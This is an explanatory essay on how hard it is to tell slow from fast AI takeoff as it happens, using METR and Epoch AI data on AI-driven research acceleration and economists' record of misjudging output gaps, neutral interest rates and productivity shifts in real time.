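# Telling slow from fast AI takeoff while it is happening

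## What slow and fast takeoff mean, and why the pace is hidden

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being a useful technology to outperforming people at nearly all intellectual work. Takeoff speed is how long that period lasts. The length matters because most responses take time. A legislature may need two years to pass a law, and engineers may need longer to build and test a safeguard. If takeoff lasts decades, institutions can make mistakes and correct them, but if it lasts months, they will have to rely on whatever they had ready at the start.

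Writers usually divide AI takeoff into "slow" and "fast", but they mean different things by the words. The post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects more than ten definitions. Some are about time, while others are about whether one project pulls away from the rest or whether progress follows its past trend. Three of the definitions about time come up often.

### Three definitions

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from when a system is roughly as capable as a human to when a system far exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. By this definition, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. The starting point is hard to identify. AI passes people at some tasks long before others, so there may never be a day when observers could agree that a system had reached human level.

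Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the change within a year if they made it a priority, so the definition depends on what AI could do, regardless of how much firms have adopted. Davidson concedes that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

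Davidson then estimates the length of takeoff by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it) it takes to train an AI that can do all the tasks than one that can do 20% of them. The best guess is a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, though Davidson finds anything from one to eight plausible. With human investment alone, effective compute in the largest training run would grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so takeoff would last eight years. If AI also does a growing share of the research, the estimate falls to five years. Allowing for uncertainty about all the inputs brings the median to about three years, with a 10% chance of less than ten months and a 10% chance of more than twelve years. Davidson expects superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly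 surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, less than a year after takeoff ends.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test that needs no judgement about what AI can do. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast if it does not. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the world economy's usual rate, so even a slow takeoff would be an upheaval. The test also allows for no takeoff, in which case output never doubles within a year.

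Statisticians already measure world output, but a detail can decide whether takeoff counts as slow or fast. Christiano worked through a simple case in reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*. Suppose that AI can replace people perfectly, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. The total nearly doubled over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so takeoff only just counts as slow.

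If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is an eighth of human output, and the total has risen by only about 12% over the previous four years. This counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential in both cases. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by this test at 40 to 50%, up from an earlier 30%, with almost all of that probability in scenarios close to the boundary between slow and fast. Davidson considered using output growth as the main measure but chose tasks instead, because bottlenecks could limit or delay AI's effect on GDP even while its capabilities were growing explosively.

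### Why "slow" can mean sooner

Despite the name, a slow takeoff means a more disrupted world at any given distance from superintelligence than a fast one does. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build AI that falls a little short of incredibly intelligent AI first, and that weaker AI would already transform the world. On the slow view, the large effects come before superintelligence, whereas on the fast view life looks fairly ordinary until shortly before superintelligence arrives.

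A slow takeoff may also finish earlier than a fast one. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that in a smooth takeoff developers use AI to build better AI from early on, which shortens the later steps, while in a sharp one they hardly do so until late. Its author holds this view only weakly, and proposes the terms "smooth" and "sharp" instead of "slow" and "fast". Some readers replied that the new terms also conflate different things. Progress can be smooth and still take only a year from the first transformative system to a superhuman one, and it can be smooth without being predictable. In any case, a minister would be wrong to conclude from the term "slow takeoff" that there is plenty of time.

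### Three growth regimes

These definitions all describe a whole takeoff, but an observer in the middle of one can see only the part that has already happened. An easier question to answer is what law the growth of capability is following now. Let C be capability on some index, and let the rate be the number of points C gains in a year. One candidate for C is the logarithm of the time horizon. The time horizon, a measure from the nonprofit evaluator METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate. If the time horizon doubles every few months, C rises in a straight line.

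Growth is steady if the rate is constant:

rate = a

It is stepped-up if, from some date on, the rate is constant but higher:

rate = b, where b is greater than a

It is self-accelerating if the rate rises with the level, because more capable AI does more to improve AI:

rate = k × C

Suppose that C stands at 100 today and is gaining 20 points a year. Each of the three laws can produce exactly that.

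| Growth regime | Two years ago | One year ago | Today | In one year | In three years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (rate 20 throughout) | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| Stepped-up (rate 10 until a year ago, then 20) | 70 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 160 | 200 |
| Self-accelerating (rate 0.2 × C) | 67 | 82 | 100 | 122 | 182 | 272 |

Steady and stepped-up growth differ only in the past, so people with good records can tell them apart, and for planning it hardly matters which is true. Stepped-up and self-accelerating growth are harder to tell apart. Over the last two years they never differ by more than three points, and a year from now they will differ by only two. If each reading of the index can be off by three points, nobody can distinguish them yet, though in five years they will be 72 points apart.

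Real data pose the same difficulty. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in the field, fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves included a constant rate of progress, separate trends for older and newer kinds of model, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of a speed-up, but several of the curves predicted held-out data well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

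A single impressive model is even harder to interpret, because different causes can produce the same score on the day of release. When Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scored above trend on coding tasks, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offered several explanations. The result might be a fluke, which is compatible with steady growth. Anthropic might have raised its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not repeat at the same rate. That would bring future progress forward and produce a jump, a one-off rise in level after which the old pace resumes. Or a feedback loop might have begun, which would mean self-acceleration.

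### What nobody can observe directly

More careful measurement would help less than one might hope, because the quantities that distinguish these laws are hidden and people can only infer them. The most familiar is true capability, which people estimate from benchmarks, and the benchmarks disagree. Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of four measures. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and where companies have trained their models hardest. It found no speed-up on the fourth, which is built from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, though that measure also had less early data for detecting a break.

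Self-acceleration depends on the share of AI research that AI itself does, which is also hidden. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but colleagues at METR disagree with that conclusion. An experiment comparing researchers with and without AI would be better evidence, but METR (2026) judges an accurate one very difficult to run. The available figures are instead researchers' own estimates, which range from about two times to about four.

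Whether acceleration can sustain itself depends heavily on the returns to that research, meaning how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Both efficiency and effort are uncertain, because analysts have to infer software efficiency from capability and computing power, and research effort now includes an unknown amount of labour by AI.

Access to a company's internal records reduces the uncertainty less than an outsider might expect. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying performance data for released and unreleased models, reviewing computing and staffing records, and interviewing about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026) describes the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models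 on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 times the previous pace, which is barely a speed-up, to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Secrecy is only part of the problem, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

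### Noise, lag and revision

Economists have long had to guide decisions by quantities they can't observe directly, and they distinguish two kinds of estimate. A real-time estimate uses only the data available at the time. A hindsight estimate is for the same date but uses revised and additional data that became available later. The difference between them shows how far decision-makers could have been misled, and for some economic quantities it has been as large as the quantity itself.

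AI already has cases like this. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from automating AI research. In November, after seeing a private version of the report and much other internal data, METR reviewed Anthropic's models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but also concludes that they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

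Real-time estimates go wrong because of noise, lag and revision, which need different remedies. Noise is random scatter in a measurement. In a trial with open-source developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time a task took by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more, so the data are consistent with either a large benefit or a small harm. More observations would narrow that interval but would not fix the other flaw METR found, which was that the choice of developers and tasks hid some of the true effect.

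Lag is the wait before a measurement exists. METR published its view of the July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covered. An index gaining 20 points a year rises about six points in that time.

Revision changes a number that people are already using. METR's earlier figure, the best published at the time, was that time horizons doubled every seven months. In 2026 METR added longer tasks to the test and removed flawed ones, and its estimates of progress rose sharply. The post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* puts the new pace at about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. Revision is the hardest of these errors to guard against because people using a number can't tell from looking at it whether it will later change.

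### Two ways to be wrong

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) finds it plausible that progress between now and 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. It describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

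For the pace of AI, the dilemma is between two possible errors. A false alarm means acting on a self-acceleration that is not happening, which gives up whatever the restrictions prevented and probably makes the next warning less credible. A miss means treating self-accelerating growth as steady, which leaves people unprepared. If a false alarm does harm F and a miss does harm M, then acting has the lower expected harm once the probability of self-acceleration exceeds F/(F + M). When a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold is 10%. A decision-maker who waits to be 95% sure is in effect assuming that a false alarm is nineteen times as harmful as a miss.

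Waiting can also leave too little time to prepare. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to build and must be working when C, the index in the table, reaches 200. Under steady growth, C reaches 200 in five years, so work can start two years from now. Under self-accelerating growth, it takes about three and a half years, so work must start within six months. Six months from now, C will be 110 if growth is steady and 110.5 if it is self-accelerating, a difference too small to detect reliably when readings can be off by three.

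## How wrong real-time estimates of hidden economic quantities have been

For decades, economists have compared their real-time estimates of hidden quantities with later estimates for the same dates. Much of this work concerns the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could sustainably produce, which economists call potential output. Inflation tends to rise when output is above potential, and workers and factories stand idle when it is below. Central banks need to know the current gap, but statisticians can measure only actual output, so economists have to estimate potential output. They often do this by fitting a trend to past output and treating the distance from the trend as the gap. Analysts of AI do much the same when they ask whether a new model is above trend.

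### Why a trend is least certain at its end

Suppose an economy's output in five successive years is 100, 103, 106, 109 and 110. The least-squares straight line through these figures reaches 110.8 in year 5, so output seems to be 0.8 below trend. Two years later, economists refit the line to seven figures. Their estimate for year 5 now depends on whether growth stayed slow or output returned to its old path.

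| Data used | Output in years 6 and 7 | Trend in year 5 | Gap in year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | Not yet known | 110.8 | −0.8 |
| Seven years, growth stays slow | 111, 112 | 109.3 | +0.7 |
| Seven years, output recovers | 115, 118 | 111.6 | −1.6 |

If growth stays slow, output in year 5 was above trend, but if output recovers, year 5 was a deeper slump than it seemed. Output in year 5 is 110 in every row, so better statistics for that year would not have helped. Economists could not tell a change of trend from a temporary fluctuation until they had data for years 6 and 7, a difficulty known as the end-of-sample problem.

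The latest figure also distorts the trend against which economists judge it. If they fit a straight line to five years of output, the last year has a weight of 60% in its own trend value, compared with 20% for the middle year. If output in year 5 had been one point higher, the trend for that year would have risen by 0.6 points and the gap between output and trend would have changed by only 0.4. Once the line includes years 6 and 7, year 5's weight falls to 18%. An AI model with an unusually high score likewise raises the end of the trend, so at first the score looks more ordinary than it may look later.

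### Eight methods and thirty years of US data

In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) measured how large these errors had been. They applied eight methods of estimating the output gap to the US output figures available in each quarter from 1965 to 1997.

Three of the methods fit a fixed curve to output: a straight line, a quadratic, and a straight line that bends at the end of 1973, when US growth slowed. A fourth, the Hodrick-Prescott filter, fits a flexible curve that balances closeness to the data against smoothness. The other four treat output as the sum of a hidden trend and a hidden cycle and estimate how each behaves. In the Watson model the trend grows at a constant average rate, while in the Harvey-Clark model the growth rate can drift. The Kuttner model adds inflation data to the Watson model, and the Gerlach-Smets model adds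 it to the Harvey-Clark model.

Orphanides and van Norden used each method to make three estimates of each quarter's gap. The real-time estimate uses only the data available at the time. The final, or hindsight, estimate uses all the data available in early 2000. The "quasi-real" estimate uses the figures from early 2000 but leaves out every quarter after the one being estimated. The real-time and quasi-real estimates cover the same quarters, so they differ only because statisticians revised the data. The quasi-real and final estimates differ because the final one also uses later quarters.

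| Method | Typical final gap | Typical total revision | Typical effect of data revision alone | Quarters with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.87 | 5.12 | 1.44 | 49% |
| Straight line with a bend | 2.58 | 1.78 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Quadratic | 2.72 | 2.91 | 1.06 | 35% |
| Hodrick-Prescott | 1.65 | 1.83 | 0.66 | 41% |
| Watson | 2.37 | 2.78 | 1.19 | 42% |
| Kuttner (Watson plus inflation) | 3.63 | 3.97 | 1.14 | 49% |
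| Harvey-Clark | 2.17 | 1.82 | 0.66 | 34% |
| Gerlach-Smets (Harvey-Clark plus inflation) | 1.95 | 2.17 | 2.05 | 41% |

*Sizes are percentages of output. The typical gap is a standard deviation, and the typical revisions are root mean squares.*

For six of the eight methods, the typical revision was larger than the typical gap. For five of them, the real-time estimate had the wrong sign in more than 40% of quarters, which is little better than chance. In real time, the straight-line method indicated that the US economy was in an extreme slump at the bottom of the 1975 recession, but its final estimate of the gap for that date is roughly zero. At the peaks of the business cycle, when a central bank most needs to know that the economy is overheating, every method underestimated the gap, and all but one did so by more than 1.5% of output on average.

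These errors persisted, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 between one quarter's revision and the next. At a correlation of 0.9, if this quarter's estimate is two points too low, the estimate made six or seven quarters later will be, on average, about one point too low. Policymakers therefore can't remove the error by averaging a few consecutive estimates.

Data revision was the smaller part of the problem. For seven of the methods, its typical effect was 28% to 62% of the typical total revision. The exception was Gerlach-Smets, whose estimated parameters were very unstable. Orphanides and van Norden conclude that real-time gaps would remain unreliable even if the first published figures were better. The same is probably true of AI. METR revised its time horizons because it changed the tasks, but even with a stable set of tasks, analysts would still be unsure where the trend is heading.

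The straight line with a bend produced the fewest wrong signs. Orphanides and van Norden supplied the date of the bend for estimates from 1977 on, because by then economists were debating the slowdown and could reasonably have included it. Knowing the date in advance makes the task much easier than having to work out when the growth regime changed.

Some methods tracked changes in the gap better than its level. The straight-line method's real-time estimates had the wrong sign half the time and were almost five points too low on average, but their correlation with the final estimates was 0.89.

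### Why inflation data did not help

Orphanides and van Norden found that adding inflation to models of potential output made revisions larger, even though inflation should help to locate potential output if output above potential pushes inflation up. The typical revision rose from 2.78 in the Watson model to 3.97 in the Kuttner model, and from 1.82 in Harvey-Clark to 2.17 in Gerlach-Smets.

Economists do not know how strongly inflation responds to the output gap, or with what delay, so they have to estimate the link from the same limited data. Estimating it adds eight parameters to the Watson model and six to Harvey-Clark. If economists knew the parameters exactly, adding inflation would cut the average standard error from 2.32 points in Harvey-Clark to 1.93 in Gerlach-Smets. After allowing for uncertainty about the parameters, the standard error is 2.46 points without inflation and 8.78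 with it. An extra indicator of AI progress could also make estimates less certain if analysts have only a few years of data on how it relates to capability.

Expert judgement did no better than these formulas. The Federal Reserve's staff estimate the gap using a range of evidence and their own judgement. Their typical revision for the 1980s and early 1990s was 2.84 points, larger than the typical gap of 2.44 points.

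### The euro area

Marcellino and Musso (2010), in *The Reliability of Real Time Estimates of the Euro Area Output Gap*, repeated the exercise for the euro area and included the gaps published by international organisations. The International Monetary Fund's real-time estimates put output 1.5% below potential on average, while its later estimates put it 0.1% below. The two sets of estimates agreed on whether output was above or below potential in 62% of quarters. Revisions to output data were again a minor cause of the difference, since real-time and final growth rates had a correlation of 0.98.

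The Hodrick-Prescott filter's real-time estimate was negative in every quarter. It had the right sign more often, in 85% of quarters, but always answering "below trend" would have scored the same. The correlation between its real-time and final gaps was 0.05, compared with 0.83 for the United States over the same years. Averaging the methods brought no meaningful gain, which Marcellino and Musso attribute to the estimates moving closely together.

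One model, which ties the hidden cycle to a survey of how fully factories are using their capacity, did well. The survey is never revised, and the model's real-time and final estimates of the gap had a correlation of 0.96 and always had the same sign. This is encouraging for indicators that measure something close to the hidden quantity and don't change after publication, but the test covers only about twenty quarters, from 2002 to 2006.

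### Whether the uncertainty bands covered the errors

*Should we be surprised by the unreliability of real-time output gap estimates?* objects that a poor central estimate does little harm if it comes with a realistic margin of error. An inaccurate forecast can still be informative, it argues, if the outcome falls within the range the forecaster expected.

Orphanides and van Norden had tested this for the four models that come with standard errors. For Watson and Kuttner, the revisions were significantly larger than the standard errors implied. Kuttner's typical revision was 3.98 points, three times its average standard error of 1.32. For Harvey-Clark and Gerlach-Smets, the revisions were about as large as expected or smaller, so the objection holds for those two. But their 95% bands included zero in almost every quarter from 1966 to 1997, so a central bank that relied on them would hardly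 ever have known whether the economy was above or below potential.

The euro-area evidence is less favourable to the objection. Marcellino and Musso cite a 2007 study by Mitchell, which found that the measures of uncertainty were also unreliable. In Marcellino and Musso's own estimates, the uncertainty bands were widest around turning points.

### Hindsight estimates also change

All these comparisons use the final estimate in place of true potential output, which nobody ever observes. Orphanides and van Norden argue that the final estimate also contains errors, so the revision is a lower bound on the real-time error. This holds only if revisions bring the estimates closer to the truth.

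Economists can test real-time estimates of the output gap without assuming that hindsight is right, because they can check the estimates' predictions against observed inflation. In *The Reliability of Inflation Forecasts Based on Output Gap Estimates*, Orphanides and van Norden did this with various measures of the gap. Many of the measures seemed quite useful when calculated in hindsight, but their real-time versions did not predict inflation nearly as well. The later data evidently added information about inflation, but forecasters could not have had it in time.

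How reliable a real-time estimate looks also depends on when one checks it. In *The Federal Reserve's Output Gap*, Quast and Wolters (2023) re-examined Rochelle Edge and Jeremy Rudd's finding that the Federal Reserve's estimates of the output gap had greatly improved. Edge and Rudd compared real-time estimates with those available two years after the end of each period. The ratio of the typical revision to the typical gap fell from 1.13 for 1980–1992 to 0.53 for 1994–2006. Quast and Wolters compared the real-time estimates with those from December 2016 instead and got ratios of 1.21 and 0.92 for the same two periods.

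Much of the difference comes from a single revision. In March 2012, after the financial crisis, Federal Reserve staff lowered their estimate of potential output, which raised their estimates of the gap as far back as 2001. Quast and Wolters find that the largest revisions follow recessions, when economists rethink their models, and can change estimates from two decades earlier. The staff's estimates had improved in that they no longer had the strong downward bias of the 1980s. But two years without much revision was too short a test of their reliability, and the same caution applies to an AI index that has been stable for two years.

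Estimates from newer statistical methods are revised less. For the Hamilton filter, which uses a regression on earlier data, Quast and Wolters calculate a ratio of 0.24 for 1980–1992 and 0.51 for 1994–2006, again judged from December 2016. For the Hodrick-Prescott filter, the ratio is about 1.1 in both periods. Smaller revisions help anyone who needs a consistent series, but they are weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that always reported a gap of zero would have no revisions at all. Quast and Wolters caution that these ratios measure only the size of revisions and can't show which gap is the most meaningful.

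### The natural rate of unemployment

The natural rate of unemployment is the hidden rate at which inflation would stay stable. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *How Precise Are Estimates of the Natural Rate of Unemployment?*, approached the problem differently. Instead of tracking revisions, they asked how precisely anyone could estimate the natural rate with forty years of US data, including data from after the date in question. In its simplest form, their model is:

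change in inflation = β × (unemployment − natural rate)

Here β is negative, so inflation rises when unemployment is below the natural rate. On a graph of the change in inflation against unemployment, the natural rate is the unemployment rate where the fitted line crosses zero. The points are widely scattered, so the line could cross zero in many places. Inflation rose after eight of the thirteen years when unemployment was between 5% and 6%, and after three of the six years when it was between 6% and 7%.

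To find the margin of error, Staiger and colleagues tested possible values of the natural rate against the data and kept those they could not reject. Their estimate for 1990 was 6.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.1% to 7.7%. If unemployment had been 6.5%, they could not have ruled out either rising or falling inflation. When they let the natural rate vary smoothly over time, the estimate hardly changed, but the interval widened to between 4.2% and 8.9%.

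Even these intervals are probably too narrow because each assumes that its model is right. Staiger and colleagues note that the natural rate may switch between regimes, and that not knowing the current regime adds further uncertainty. An observer of AI takeoff faces the same problem with far less than forty years of data.

### The neutral interest rate

The neutral interest rate, or r*, is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. It is even harder to estimate than the output gap. The standard method comes from Laubach and Williams (2001), in *Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest*, who model it as:

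r* = c × g + z

In this equation, g is the economy's trend growth rate, c is a constant that turned out to be close to one, and z stands for everything else, such as people's willingness to save. Both g and z are hidden, so Laubach and Williams infer them from how output and inflation behave at different interest rates, which also requires estimating the output gap.

The main estimate of r* ranged from 1.3% to 4.5% between 1961 and 2000, with an average standard error of 2.0 percentage points. A 95% interval of two standard errors on each side would be about eight points wide, more than twice the estimate's whole range over those forty years. Other versions of the estimate had average standard errors between about 1 and 2.5 points.

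Laubach and Williams also compared estimates that use only past data with estimates that use the whole period. The typical difference was 0.9 percentage points, slightly more than the typical variation in r* (0.8). Only about a tenth of the error disappeared each quarter. True real-time errors would have been larger, because the model's parameters were fitted to the full forty years of data.

In *Estimating Equilibrium Real Interest Rates in Real Time*, Clark and Kozicki (2004) removed that advantage by using the data as published over 22 years. Later data changed some estimates by several percentage points, and data revisions changed older estimates by another one or two. Clark and Kozicki suggest that the historical average of the real interest rate was a more accurate guide in real time than the model. Laubach and Williams had found the opposite in a simulation, where a central bank did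 better by updating r* than by assuming a constant 3%. But their simulated central bank knew potential output exactly, which no real central bank does.

More recent work has not made r* much easier to estimate. In *Comparing Apples to Apples* (Liberty Street Economics, 2025), Sophia Cho and John Williams reconstructed the real-time estimates that a later version of the model would have produced since the mid-1990s. The estimate rose by 1.75 percentage points during the productivity boom of the late 1990s and then fell back. It dropped by 1.5 points after the financial crisis and stayed near 0.5% through the 2010s. In 2020 the pandemic made the data so volatile that the New York Fed stopped publishing estimates for about two years, before resuming with a modified model. During that gap, it had no official estimate while US inflation climbed to its highest level in forty years.

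Estimates of r* made in hindsight are disputed too. Buncic argues in *On a Standard Method for Measuring the Natural Rate of Interest* that the later version misapplies a statistical procedure, which exaggerates the long decline in r*. Some commentators prefer to infer r* from bond prices, but Cho and Williams conclude in a second Liberty Street Economics post, from August 2025, that bond prices add no information about future real rates beyond the models' estimates. Policymakers have used the models' estimates despite their imprecision. According to *Instability, imprecision and inconsistent use of equilibrium real interest rate estimates*, Janet Yellen cited them as Federal Reserve chair to explain why the Fed had kept interest rates low for so long.

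The New York Fed now publishes its real-time estimates separately from its current estimates for past periods, so anyone can check how much a figure has changed since policymakers first saw it.

### The misjudged 1970s

US inflation rose to double digits in the 1970s, and the economist Athanasios Orphanides blames much of this on a misjudged output gap. Productivity growth had slowed, but the official estimates of potential output, which Federal Reserve staff took from the Council of Economic Advisers, kept rising at close to the old pace. The economy therefore seemed to have far more slack than it did, and the Federal Reserve kept interest rates low to put the idle capacity to work. Orphanides and van Norden note that official gap estimates from this period were revised even more than the Federal Reserve's own later estimates.

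Orphanides tested this account with the Taylor rule, a formula from 1993 that many economists regard as a description of good policy. It sets the interest rate as:

interest rate = inflation + r* + ½ × (inflation − target) + ½ × output gap

*Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (Orphanides, 2000) applied this rule to the data published during the 1970s and found that its recommendations did not differ greatly from what the Federal Reserve did. A central bank following a respected rule could therefore have made much the same mistake.

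The formula also shows how much a wrong estimate can raise inflation. Suppose output is at potential but officials believe it is 4% below. The last term then makes the interest rate two points too low. Inflation rises until the term before it adds the two points back, which happens when inflation is four points above target. Laubach and Williams derive a similar result for r*, in which inflation settles two points above target if the central bank's estimate stays one point too low.

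Orphanides, in *The quest for prosperity without inflation*, concludes that advocates of such rules are wrong to think the rules would avoid the excesses of that era. Orphanides and Williams, in *Monetary Policy Mistakes and the Evolution of Inflation Expectations*, find that the period's attempts to fine-tune the economy might have succeeded if officials had known the natural rate of unemployment in real time. Orphanides and Williams (2002) had earlier observed that such quantities are especially hard to measure during structural change. AI takeoff would also be a structural change, so estimates of its pace may be least accurate when people most need them.

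Other economists put more weight on what officials believed about inflation. On one account, US policymakers adopted a view common in Britain, that wage demands and import prices caused inflation and monetary policy could do little about it. Supporters of this account point out that the Federal Reserve had deliberately held interest rates above inflation in 1969 and 1970 to cool the economy, so it knew how to fight inflation before it changed course. Others argue that the Federal Reserve responded too weakly as inflation rose, whatever it believed about the gap.

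Economists also disagree about which real-time gap to use. *Taylor Rules and the Great Inflation* (Nikolsko-Rzhevskyy and Papell, 2009) uses estimates of full employment and the natural rate that economists published in the 1970s. The official figures may have been more optimistic than the best research of the time. If so, officials could have known better, and part of their mistake was trusting the official figures over that research.

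Orphanides's comparison shows that misjudged data were enough to justify policy much like that of the 1970s. It cannot show that officials set interest rates for that reason, so it is uncertain how much of the inflation the misjudged output gap caused. The size of the misjudgement is much less open to dispute, because the original estimates are still on record.

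## How long it took to recognise past productivity shifts and recessions

Observers of AI care more about whether a trend has changed pace than about the distance from it. The closest economic precedent is US labour productivity, or output per hour of work. In hindsight, it grew by close to 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, by about 1.5% until 1995, and by about 3% again for roughly a decade. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, point out that each shift was about as large as the standard deviation of annual productivity growth. The first year of a new era could therefore easily look like an ordinary good or bad year.

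### What forecasters believed at the time

At the start of 1970, the President's Council of Economic Advisers put trend productivity growth at 2.8% a year. It lowered its estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Economists now date the slowdown to 1973, so the Council took about six years to reach the figure that looks right in hindsight. Academic economists were no quicker, and began to agree that growth had slowed only in the late 1970s.

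The 1990s acceleration took almost as long to recognise. Edge and colleagues collected the estimates that the Council, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and a survey of private forecasters published early each year. The table's last column gives the official figure for 1996 productivity growth as it stood at each date.

| Early in | CBO | Council | Private forecasters | Growth in 1996, as then published |
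|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | – |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | – |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2002 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

*Percent a year.*

Many economists date the acceleration in productivity to the end of 1995, so most of the change in the forecasts came about four years late. The Council still expected 1.3% growth in early 1999, even though a higher number would have improved the White House's budget outlook. The CBO then overshot and cut its estimate by half a percentage point after the 2001 recession.

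In early 1997, official figures put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.7%, below the old trend, so forecasters had good reason to think that productivity growth was slowing. Two years later, the official figure for 1996 was 2.5%.

Late in 1999, statisticians also began to count software as investment, which raised measured output. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) credits this and other changes with helping the data better reflect the acceleration. But the new methods added 0.4 percentage points a year to measured growth in 1987–1994 and only 0.2 points in 1995–1998, so on their own they made the acceleration look smaller. The growth estimate for 1996 had already risen to 2.5% before the new methods took effect. Average growth for 1989–1995 has also been revised substantially, from 0.89% in the September 1996 data to 1.51% in the June 2026 data.

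### Why they learned slowly

A simple formula reproduces these forecasts well:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The gain, 0.115, is the share of each surprise that forecasters treat as a lasting change. Edge and colleagues took this value from an earlier statistical study of US growth and found that the formula followed even the small dips and upturns in the private forecasts.

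If the trend jumped from 1.5% to 3%, and growth was then exactly 3% every year, with no noise or revisions, the formula would put the trend at 1.7% after one year, 2.2% after five and 2.6% after ten. The estimate would take nearly six years to reflect half of the increase.

A higher gain makes the estimate adjust faster but also react more to noise. With a gain of 0.219, the formula closes half the gap to a new trend in under three years. On the 1970s data as first published, its trend estimate falls from 2.8% in early 1974 to 1.3% a year later, then rises to 1.9% by 1977. The estimate also nearly halves between early 1995 and early 1997, from 1.5% to 0.8%, just as the true trend was rising.

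The best gain depends on how much the trend tends to shift compared with the noise, and economists know this only roughly. One estimate that Edge and colleagues cite has a 90% confidence interval that includes zero, the value for a trend that never shifts.

### What statistical tests found

Formal tests were no faster. If an economist had correctly guessed that the productivity trend changed at the end of 1995 and tested for a break at that date every quarter, the result would not have been significant at the 10% level until the last quarter of 2001, six years later. This is true even with today's revised data.

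To find a break in productivity growth without choosing a date in advance, economists split the data at every possible date, measure how much better two trends fit than one, and test whether the largest improvement is more than chance would produce. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, reviewed such tests and applied them to productivity in durable-goods manufacturing. According to van Norden (2010), in *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth*, Hansen used data up to April 2001 and found a break in the mid-1990s, around 1994 in some series and in 1997 in others. Hansen found no break in the early 1970s. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016) instead found a single break, most likely in the early 1970s, that roughly halved the growth rate. The two studies used different data and methods, but even with decades of hindsight, economists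 have no agreed list of breaks.

These tests are also unreliable near the ends of the data, so economists usually don't test for breaks in the first or last 15% of observations. With forty years of data, that leaves out the latest six years, which are the ones that matter for judging whether growth has just sped up.

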